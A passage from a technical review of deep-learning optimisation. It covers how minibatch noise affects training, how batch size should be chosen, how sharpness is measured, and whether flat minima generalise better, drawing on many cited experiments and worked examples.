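Ignashin and colleagues find that the variance of the parameters in nearly flat directions keeps growing in proportion to the number of training steps. The parameters drift freely along the valley floor, while the walls confine them in the steep directions. They measured this split in a very small language model, for which they could compute the whole Hessian. Their test on the larger model covered only steep directions, so the evidence for free drift comes from smaller networks.

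They also argue that Brownian motion is the wrong model even in directions that do settle. In Brownian motion, random forces push a particle over a fixed surface. In SGD, each batch replaces the surface, so both the slope and the curvature change from step to step. This matters in the earlier case where half the training examples give a parabola with curvature 30, half give a flat line, and training diverges with η = 0.1 and one example per step.

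The Brownian model predicts that this run is stable. It requires η times the variance of the curvature to be less than twice the average curvature λ. Here λ = 15, so the limit is 30, and η times the variance is 0.1 × 225 = 22.5. The exact condition for SGD lowers the limit to λ(2 − ηλ) = 7.5, which the run exceeds. The limits differ because the Brownian model is continuous and leaves out the overshoot from finite steps.

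This also contradicts the rule that only η/B matters. In the same example, training converges with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 1 but diverges with a learning rate of 0.14 and a batch size of 14, although η/B is 0.01 in both cases. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also explains why linear scaling fails at large learning rates or small batch sizes.

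Other scaling rules don't transfer reliably either. Dang and colleagues tested more than 200 of them for the Muon optimiser. For a language model, the best overall rule was to keep the learning rates fixed and raise the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For an image classifier, the best rule was to raise the learning rates with the square root of the batch size.

Differences between directions may be part of the reason. Dang and colleagues raised a language model's batch size 16-fold at various points in a run. When they switched between steps 1,000 and 9,000, the loss after a further 8% of training was higher than in a run that kept the small batch. Keeping the small-batch updates in just the 768 steepest of 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of this short-term gap, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. For switches at steps 11,000 and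 12,000, when the learning rate was decaying, keeping the small-batch updates in the steepest directions made no significant difference.

### Do noisy runs end up somewhere else?

If gradient noise pushes the parameters out of a minimum, the loss should sometimes jump as they cross a ridge. Wu and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't jump much once training has reached a minimum, and they call the supposed escapes "too subtle to fit practice".

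Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether noise leads training to a different region. They trained GPT-2 on web text and an image classifier on 5 million synthetic photographs, using each example only once. Partway through a small-batch run, they switched to a large batch. The loss fell sharply and then followed almost the same curve as a run that used the large batch from the start, apart from a shift in time. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also computed similar functions.

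If the small batch had moved the parameters into a better or worse region, the loss curves should have stayed apart. Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy runs follow a "golden path", roughly the route of gradient descent without noise. Similar loss curves don't prove that the parameters were close together, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim they were.

The result was different when Vyas and colleagues trained on the same examples repeatedly. Large-batch runs were ahead at first, but small-batch runs ended with a lower loss on new data. They take this to mean that noise helped the parameters escape bad minima. But small batches might instead help for a reason unrelated to random jolts.

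### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to get the benefits of small batches without the noise. They trained an 18-layer network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, first with a well-tuned version of SGD and then with the gradient over the whole training set at every step. These are the accuracies on new photographs:

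| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 128 photographs per batch | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

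Longer training and the cap closed about 90% of the 20-point gap. Without them, the full-batch run took only 300 steps and its loss tended to spike, so most of its disadvantage came from poor optimisation. With the cap, training loss was about as low as with SGD, but accuracy was still about two percentage points lower.

The penalty supplied the rest. It changes the loss to

L(w) + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L_b(w)‖²,

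where the average runs over fixed blocks of training photographs and L_b is the loss on one block. The average squared gradient equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between blocks. Training with this penalty therefore favours places where the blocks agree about the slope, which are the places where batch noise would be weak.

Ordinary SGD has this preference built in. Let two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ take turns. The first step moves the parameters, which changes the gradient that the second batch gives. Averaged over both orders, the total movement is approximately

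−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2) ∇(g₁·g₂).

The last term points towards places where the two gradients agree more. To this order of accuracy, a pass of SGD is equivalent to smooth descent on the penalised loss. The argument does not depend on fresh random batches. In line with this, SGD still reached 95.25% when Geiping and colleagues used the same batches in the same order on every pass. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already had the penalty's benefit.

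Simple random noise didn't help nearly as much. Adding noise of one fixed strength to the untreated full-batch gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by noise raised it only to 79.25%. These runs used the poor initial settings, so they don't show how much noise could improve a well-tuned run. Wu and colleagues found that artificial noise can work about as well as SGD's if it has the right size and covariance, even if its distribution is different.

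Randomly cropping and flipping the photographs also added noise. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten fixed, altered copies of the training set in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same copies. With random cropping restored, the full-batch recipe also beat the SGD baseline on two deeper networks of the same family and a DenseNet, but fell slightly short on a VGG network.

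The experiment rules out the claim that good performance on CIFAR-10 requires gradient noise. It doesn't show that batch noise has no effect in ordinary training, because the penalty deliberately imitates one of its effects. It also doesn't make full-batch training practical, since that took far more computation than SGD to reach the same accuracy. The full-batch runs made ten times as many passes over the data, and the penalty added further computation.

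### How noise lowers sharpness

Noise can also move training towards lower curvature without pushing the parameters over a ridge. One example is the earlier valley with the loss ½sx² − ½s, where x is the distance from the floor and s is the curvature across the valley. The floor slopes down towards larger s.

If batches add noise with variance σ² to the slope across the valley, then with η = 0.1 each step gives

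new x = (1 − 0.1s)x + noise with variance 0.01σ²,
new s = s + 0.05(1 − x²).

As with the jumps at the edge of stability, a displacement to either side lowers s, towards the wider part of the valley, so the effects of random pushes don't cancel out. The curvature stops changing on average when the average of x² is 1. Without noise, only the jumps at the edge of stability can make x² that large, so s rises to 20, but with noise the average reaches 1 at a lower curvature.

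Setting the average of x² to 1 in the first equation gives (1 − 0.1s)² = 1 − 0.01σ². If a single example has a noise variance of 64, the valley settles at about these curvatures:

| Batch size | Noise variance | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 19.6 |
| Full batch | 0 | 20.0 |

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend this reasoning to networks. They predict that the sharpness settles below 2/η by

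ηbσ²/(4a),

where σ² is the noise variance along the steepest direction, a measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and b is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient, leaving out its part along the steepest direction. They call this difference the stochastic sharpness gap. Because σ² is proportional to 1/B, doubling the batch size should halve the gap.

They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01, which puts the full-batch limit at 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at about 208 with full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131. The gap shrank somewhat faster than predicted as batches grew, roughly as B^(−1.27). The values the formula gives depend heavily on how one measures a, so the trend is better evidence for the formula than any single value.

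Song and colleagues had found that updates in the dominant directions hardly lower the loss. According to *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026), these updates affect sharpness instead. The paper averages the gradient over the fluctuations in the dominant directions, which leaves a correction that pushes towards lower sharpness. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness closer to that of SGD, so a non-random term again replaced random noise, as in Geiping and colleagues' experiment.

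Gradient noise doesn't always favour flatness, however. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which SGD has no built-in preference for flat or sharp solutions, and the data partly determine which it moves towards. In deep linear networks, SGD finds the least sharp solution if the label noise is equally strong in every output. If the label noise is uneven, sharpness can rise during training.

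### Choosing a batch size

For language models that see each piece of text only once, little evidence supports the heat picture's reason for using small batches, which is that their noise helps training. Vyas and colleagues found that larger batches always gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. Small batches can still be the better choice because each step needs less data and computation.

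In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) compared batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, training on a fixed amount of text. In a model with 30 million parameters, all four optimisers they tried did best with the smallest batches, where the differences between them almost disappeared. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with one sequence per batch matched a standard AdamW setup with 512. They used published settings for AdamW and didn't tune them for this test. In a smaller model where they did tune AdamW, SGD did slightly worse than it.

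Their explanation is that choosing a small step requires less information about the distant surface, so a simple optimiser is good enough. Noise does little harm because the models stop training far from a minimum, where the gradient is still large compared with the noise.

Many earlier attempts at very small batches failed because of Adam's settings. Adam's record of typical gradient sizes fades by a factor β₂ at each step, so with smaller batches it covers less text. Marek and colleagues keep the amount of text constant by using

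new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size).

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to 1 raises β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.9999. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, much less than the usual rules suggest. Square-root scaling would raise it 32-fold.

Smaller batches aren't always better. *Nexus* (2026) reports that halving the batch from 256 to 128 raised the loss of models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by more than 0.02. Most other settings stayed the same, so retuning might have narrowed the difference. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can still be millions of tokens on a large cluster.

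Training can also start with small batches and use larger ones later, which reduces the effect of gradient noise just as lowering the learning rate does. Fazla and colleagues increased the batch size as the parameters moved away from their starting point. In models with up to a billion parameters, this reached a lower loss than either a small or a large fixed batch size on the same amount of text, and took less than a tenth as many steps as the small-batch run.

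The case for noise is stronger when a model reads the same text many times. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The loss on new text was lowest with about 64 sequences per batch. For the largest model, it was 2.977 with 64 and 3.124 with 512. Late in training, the larger batch had the lower training loss, so slow optimisation can't explain its higher loss on new text.

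With only 16 sequences per batch, the training loss fell further but the loss on new text rose, so more noise was not always better. Min then added other protection against overfitting, such as splitting the text into different sequences on each pass. The best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128, perhaps because they now needed less regularisation from noise. This fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that explicit regularisation can replace small batches. It therefore makes sense to tune batch size and regularisation together when training on repeated data.

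The best batch size also depends on the time available, because small batches take many more steps. Min's largest model did best with a large batch on 64 graphics processors when there was time for only 8,000 steps, but a smaller batch on 16 processors gave a lower loss when there was time for 32,000.

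## Do flat minima generalise better?

Batch noise can lower sharpness, but this helps only if flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, meaning that they perform better on new data for the same training loss. This claim can mean that the flatter of two networks usually generalises better, that the flattest networks all generalise well while some sharp ones do too, or that every network that generalises well is flat. Evidence for one version need not support the others, and the answer also depends on how one measures flatness.

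### Ways to measure flatness

The usual measures are:

- **Sharpness**, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.
- **Trace**, the sum of all the eigenvalues.
- **Average-case rise**, the mean increase in loss when every parameter receives random noise with standard deviation ρ. At a minimum, this is about ½ρ² times the trace.
- **Worst-case rise**, the greatest increase in loss within a distance ρ. At a minimum, this is about ½ρ² times the sharpness.
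- **Adaptive versions** of these, which perturb each parameter in proportion to its own size.

These measures can disagree about which of two minima is flatter. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters. At one minimum, one curvature is 100 and the rest are 0. At another, all the curvatures are 1. The first minimum has 100 times the sharpness of the second but a tenth of its trace.

### Why flatness might help

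The oldest argument that flat minima generalise better is based on description length. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error. Any weights in that region give nearly the same error, so one can write them down with few digits.

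Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and we accept a rise in loss of 0.01. If the curvature is 2, the weight can be off by 0.1 either way, so it takes about 3.3 bits to specify. If the curvature is 200, it can be off by only 0.01 and takes about 6.6 bits. The argument also relies on a general principle from statistics, that models with shorter descriptions generalise better.

This assumes that listing the weights at that minimum is the shortest way to describe the function. In the two-parameter model with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², we need more precision to specify the minimum at (10, 0.1) than the one at (1, 1). But both compute the same function, so we could describe it by writing down (1, 1) instead.

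A second argument that flat minima generalise better is usually made with a drawing, which shows the loss on new data as a copy of the training loss shifted slightly to one side. The shift barely raises the loss at the bottom of a wide valley but raises it much more in a narrow one. If the curve shifts by 0.1, the loss at the training minimum rises by 0.01 where the curvature is 2 and by 1 where it is 200.

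The drawing assumes that the curve moves equally far at both minima. If new data instead change the slope by the same amount g at both, each lowest point moves by g/λ, where λ is the curvature, and the trained network's loss is g²/(2λ) above the new minimum. With g = 0.2, that gap is 0.01 where the curvature is 2 but only 0.0001 where it is 200, so the sharp minimum does better. If g² grows in proportion to the curvature, as the variance of gradient noise often does near a minimum, the two minima do equally well. The drawing therefore can't show that flat minima generalise better without evidence about how the loss changes between datasets.

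The third argument uses the PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the error of a randomly perturbed network on new data. Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution over parameters, such as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around zero. After training, we put the same noise around the trained parameters w. With n training examples, and leaving out some small terms, it is very likely that

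average error on new data ≤ average training error + ‖w‖/(2σ√n),

where both averages run over the noise. At a flat minimum, we can use a larger σ before the training error rises, which gives a better guarantee. If w has length 50 and there are 50,000 examples, the last term is 2.2 for σ = 0.05 and 0.22 for σ = 0.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so only the larger noise gives a useful bound.

This argument could show at most that flatness is sufficient for good generalisation, because a network with a poor guarantee may still perform well. The guarantee also applies to the noisy network, not the trained one. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noted that almost all the bounds available for deep networks were too loose to rule out any error rate.

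### Large batches and sharp minima

The study that did most to spread the idea is Keskar and colleagues' *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam, using either 256 examples per batch or a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let each parameter w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the greatest rise in loss. They expressed the rise as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss. These are averages over five random starts:

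| Task and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech sounds | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

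The large-batch network was sharper and less accurate every time, but the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. On digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), sharpness rose only ninefold, but accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

Batch size also affects how far the solution lies from the starting point. The small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far away as the large-batch ones, a difference that *Train longer, generalize better* also mentions. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the gap in accuracy to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. With a suitable learning rate and warmup, batches of up to 8,192 images caused no loss of accuracy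 on ImageNet.

Keskar and colleagues' own attempts to improve large-batch training also fit poorly with the sharpness explanation. When they shifted, rotated and flipped the training photographs, the accuracy gap closed for the deep CIFAR-10 network, which reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. Its large-batch sharpness fell from 925 to 469, but that was still more than 50 times the small-batch value without those alterations. Keskar and colleagues took this as a sign that the alterations had only partly fixed the problem. It could equally mean that something other than sharpness had lowered the accuracy.

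### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's predictions. For example, the equivalent minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do equally well on any data, although the first has sharpness 2 and the second about 100.

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network has the same effect. If we multiply the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α, curvatures within the first layer are multiplied by 1/α² and those within the next by α². With α = 0.1, a curvature of 5 in the first layer becomes 500. For any minimum with nonzero curvature, we can find an equivalent one as sharp as we like by making α small or large enough. In deep networks, rescaling can often sharpen many directions at once.

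The worst-case rise has the same weakness. If we shrink a layer until its weight vector has length ρ, setting the layer to zero is a perturbation of size ρ. This makes the network's output constant, and the loss is usually high. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because Dinh and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks it is infinite at every minimum.

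This rules out the claim that a network must be flat to generalise well, at least for these measures, since any good network has a sharp equivalent. But among the minima that training reaches, the flatter ones may still generalise better. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 won't normally settle at (10, 0.1), and people don't rescale layers by hand before testing a network. Dinh and colleagues also couldn't extend their argument to a version of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches only a random 100-dimensional slice. By that version, the large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

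### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply is to use a measure that rescaling can't change. Adaptive measures do this by multiplying the size of each perturbation by the size of the parameter. In the two-parameter model, the adaptive version of the trace is

w₁² × (curvature along w₁) + w₂² × (curvature along w₂) = w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁² = 2

at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that adaptive measures also cancel the main rescalings in modern image networks and transformers, where normalisation layers and attention allow further changes of scale.

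Adaptive measures still depend on how confident a classifier is. For example, a classifier with one weight w that correctly classifies a single training example with input 1 has a margin of w and a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its adaptive curvature, which is w² times the ordinary curvature, is about 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10. The more confident classifier therefore looks about 90 times flatter, although both put every input in the same class. Dividing the outputs by their overall spread removes this effect, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report results with and without that step.

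A harder problem is that several sharpness measures are unaffected by rescaling but disagree with one another. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a model that multiplies each input by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and adds up the results. For suitably chosen perturbation sizes, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness depends only on the largest absolute value.

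The solution with products (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than the one with (½, ½, ½, ½) by the average-case measure, because its products sum to 1 rather than 2. It is sharper by the worst-case measure, because its largest product is 1 rather than ½. The average-case measure favours the better solution when the correct answer depends on only a few of the inputs, and the worst-case measure does when the answer depends on all of them about equally. Invariance therefore fixes the definition of flatness but doesn't show that flat solutions generalise.

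### What large comparisons found

Researchers test whether sharpness predicts generalisation in practice by comparing many networks. Most of these experiments use Kendall's τ, which is the share of all network pairs in which the sharper network generalises worse, minus the share in which it generalises better. A τ of 0.4 means that the flatter network generalises better in 70% of pairs.

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, 2,187 in all. They stopped each run at about the same training loss. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared how well over 40 measures predicted generalisation. Measures based on sharpness did best overall.

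The table gives τ for two of these measures. The worst-case measure is the length of the weight vector divided by the largest perturbation size at which even the most damaging perturbation keeps the training error at or below 10%. The magnitude-aware version scales each parameter's perturbation to that parameter's size. Each row except the last compares networks that differ in only one setting.

| Setting that differs | Worst-case measure | Magnitude-aware version |
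|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| All networks together | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reversed the relation for the worst-case measure. The overall figures are also less impressive than they look. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that captured only a network's depth and guessed between networks of equal depth would score 0.36.

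Average results can also hide settings in which a measure consistently fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same collection and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation in at least one experimental setting.

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the test to larger networks, including vision transformers. They used adaptive measures and compared only networks with the same design and training set. Their main measure is the largest rise in loss they can find by changing each parameter by up to a small fraction of its size, such as 0.2%.

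| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Close to zero or negative |
| CLIP, a model of images and captions, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Little use on ImageNet, negative on unusual images such as sketches |
| BERT fine-tuned to judge pairs of sentences | 50 | τ at most 0.04 |
| 18-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 | 200 | τ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
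| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No consistent positive relation, and τ as low as −0.68 |

A negative relation means the sharper networks did better. The BERT models differed only in their random seeds, yet their error on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness barely predicted which would fail. The flattest networks did not reliably generalise well in any of these settings.

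The convolutional networks show how both studies can be right. Among networks trained on photographs altered in the same way, flatter ones generalised clearly better, much as Jiang and colleagues had found. But changing how the photographs were altered changed accuracy without a corresponding change in sharpness, so the relation no longer held when all the networks were pooled.

The learning rate explains much of the rest. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, as at the edge of stability, higher rates went with lower sharpness. A high rate often improves a network trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high rate also produces flatter networks, but it damages what the model learned from its much larger original dataset, so they do worse on unusual images. Sharpness in these experiments seems to track the learning rate, whether or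 not a higher rate improves accuracy.

Some measures also don't reflect how hard the task is. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The error on new data was very different across the three datasets, but a PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same value for all of them.

Sharpness can therefore help compare runs that differ in one or two familiar settings, such as batch size. Held-out examples are more reliable and easier to use for choosing between networks trained with different data, regularisation or starting points.

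### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness causes good generalisation, training for flatness should help. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a method for this, usually called SAM. In place of the loss at w, it aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance r of w. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each step uses an approximation:

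1. Compute the gradient g at the current parameters w.
2. Move uphill by a distance r, to w + r × g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient.

A valley with the loss ½sx², where x is the displacement from the floor and s is the curvature across the valley, shows why SAM can favour flat regions. As at the edge of stability, a displacement from the floor causes gradient descent to lower s, moving towards a wider part of the valley. Each step lowers s by ½ηx², where η is the learning rate, so s changes very little near the floor. With η = 0.1 and x = 0.01, one step lowers s by 0.000005. SAM with r = 0.1 measures the gradient at about x = 0.11 instead and lowers s by about 0.0006, 121 times as much, without a large jump across the valley.

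Foret and colleagues report that SAM improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and in fine-tuning, setting several records at the time. SAM also handled wrong labels in the training data about as well as methods designed for this. SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the usual computation, so a fair test gives the ordinary optimiser twice as many steps.

These gains show that SAM is useful, but not that flatness is the reason. SAM changes the gradient at every step, which alters the course of training, so its solutions may differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect generalisation more than sharpness does.

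Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examine whether flatness explains generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks. They find three cases, depending on the network and the data. In the first, they prove that the flattest solutions generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and so do the solutions found by methods that minimise sharpness. In the third, some of the flattest solutions again generalise badly, but these methods still find ones that generalise well. Low sharpness can't explain why the methods succeed in the third case, because the bad solutions are just as flat.

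SAM doesn't always find flat minima, either. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on small photographs, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which they chose because rescaling layers doesn't affect them. Networks trained with these methods, including SAM, often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them. They were also often more accurate and more robust to damaged images, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

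This may be partly because weight decay and altered images tend to leave a network less certain about its training examples, and the cross-entropy loss is more sharply curved where predictions are uncertain. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that regularisation works by finding flat minima.

### Flat but bad, sharp but good

Flatness measures how much the training loss changes when the parameters change, so it doesn't reflect errors in weights that matter only for new data. If a feature is absent from every training example, for instance, changing its weight has no effect on the training loss. A minimum can therefore be completely flat even when that weight is badly wrong, and the network will make errors on new examples that contain the feature.

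Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) prove in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that flat minima can generalise worse than sharp ones even when the loss is convex and smooth, a particularly simple setting for training. Their definition of flatness is strict: the training loss must be zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution. In some problems, a solution that meets this definition still has a high loss on new data, however many training examples there are, while a sharp solution does as well as possible.

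They also analyse the exact version of SAM, which finds the true highest point within its search radius r at each step. It reaches flat minima quickly, but if r is larger than ρ, the loss on new data after T steps can be as large as a constant times η²(r − ρ)²T. With a fixed learning rate, if r exceeds ρ by even about 1/√T, this loss may not shrink as T grows. The practical version of SAM can do equally badly, and it can also converge to a sharp minimum. Ordinary gradient descent generalises as well as possible on the same problems.

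Such examples prove that flatness alone does not guarantee good generalisation, but they come from specially built losses and data. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study more natural ones. Their networks have two layers, an activation function such as ReLU, and enough hidden units to fit every training example exactly. The correct outputs depend on only a few directions in the input. The inputs are Gaussian, so no feature is likely to be missing from the whole training set.

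Their measure is the trace, which rescaling can change, so they first rescale each network to make its trace as small as possible. In the two-parameter model, this would mean comparing every function at its equivalent of (1, 1). They then prove that one broad class of bad solutions, whose hidden units point in the wrong directions, still has a trace well above the minimum. For ReLU networks with n training examples, it is at least about √n times the minimum, up to constants and logarithms, or roughly 100 times with 10,000 examples. Rescaling therefore can't make these bad networks as flat as the flattest ones, even though Dinh and colleagues showed that it can make a good network sharp.

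Vardhan and colleagues also prove that every solution close to the lowest possible trace generalises, if the data contain little noise and the network can approximate the correct function well. For the sum of a few simple functions that they study, this is the best support so far for the claim that the flattest networks generalise well. The result doesn't cover networks that are only fairly flat, and it doesn't show that training finds the flattest ones.

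Sharp solutions can also be good simply because some tasks need precision. Suppose a classifier has to place a boundary at θ between two groups of points, each a distance g from it. Its confidence at a point x depends on k(x − θ), where k is the steepness of the boundary. If g halves, k has to double to keep the classifier equally confident. The curvature of the loss with respect to θ is proportional to k², so it quadruples. The narrower gap makes the minimum sharper, although the classifier classifies every point correctly in both cases.

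Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. When they brought the classes in artificial datasets closer together, networks that classified new points perfectly ended at sharper minima. They conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. On this view, a network at a very flat minimum may have learned too simple a function. No single level of sharpness would then suit every task, and they found none that did in their image experiments.

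### Evidence from delayed generalisation

In some training runs, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. This is called grokking, and it lets researchers see what else changes when generalisation begins. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used it to compare flatness with neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of each class gather into tight clusters. Both appeared at about the time generalisation began.

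Han and colleagues then found that encouraging or preventing the clusters made no difference to how well networks generalised. But a penalty that pushed networks away from flatness delayed generalisation, even on tasks where grokking doesn't normally occur. They conclude that flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

Relative flatness does not change when a network's layers are rescaled. However, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the upper bound used to make it practical can change even when the network's predictions don't. The bound includes the squared length of the final layer's weights. Adding the same number to the corresponding weight of every class changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For example, if two classes have weights 1 and −1 on a feature, adding 10 to both gives the same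 probabilities but raises the squared length from 2 to 202.

A penalty based on this bound can therefore treat identical networks differently. Opazo took 45 trained networks, made a copy of each with the same predictions but a bound 100 times as large, and trained both for one step with the penalty. Afterwards, the predictions differed in every pair, whereas they still matched when the penalty used a corrected bound that ignores such shifts. The original penalty also keeps falling as the shared part of the weights grows, even though that growth has nothing to do with flatness.

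In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the original penalty lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after its removal. But the networks didn't consistently memorise first and generalise later, as they would if the penalty delayed only generalisation. Opazo's experiments with the corrected and exact versions didn't settle whether flatness is necessary.

Jiang and colleagues had pointed out that a penalty on any property can make the loss harder to minimise for unrelated reasons, so a network that does badly under the penalty may simply have trained badly. A convincing test would have to change flatness while keeping the training loss, prediction confidence and training speed nearly the same.

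## Are solutions found in proportion to their volume?

Flat solutions take up more of parameter space, which might make training more likely to find them, whether or not they generalise better. According to the volume hypothesis, which builds on this idea, training tends to find the kind of solution that fills the most space among those that fit the training data, and networks generalise because this kind does well on new data. On this view, the architecture determines which functions take up a lot of space, and the optimiser only has to lower the loss.

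Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, distinguish the volume hypothesis, which is about which solutions training reaches, from the claim that flat minima generalise well. Training could reliably find the widest solutions even if they generalised badly. A kind of solution can also have a large total volume because it consists of very many narrow regions, none of them flat.

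Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of a parameter setting depends only on its loss and on how likely it was before training. They think this is probably false for real networks. A weaker version compares two low-loss regions, A and B:

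odds of ending in A rather than B = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

The density is the chance that training ends in a region, divided by the region's volume. The weaker version requires only that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio.

### What a volume ratio hides

If one region is 1% wider than another in every one of a million dimensions, its volume is 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321, times as large. With the 13,002 parameters of the digit-reading network, the factor is still about 10^56. Ratios this large might seem to outweigh any bias in the optimiser.

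But this calculation assumes that one region is an enlarged copy of the other. If one region is instead 1% wider than the other in half of the million dimensions and 1% narrower in the other half, their average widths are the same, but the first region's volume is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^22. Real low-loss regions are far more irregular, so their widths in a few directions give a poor estimate of their volumes.

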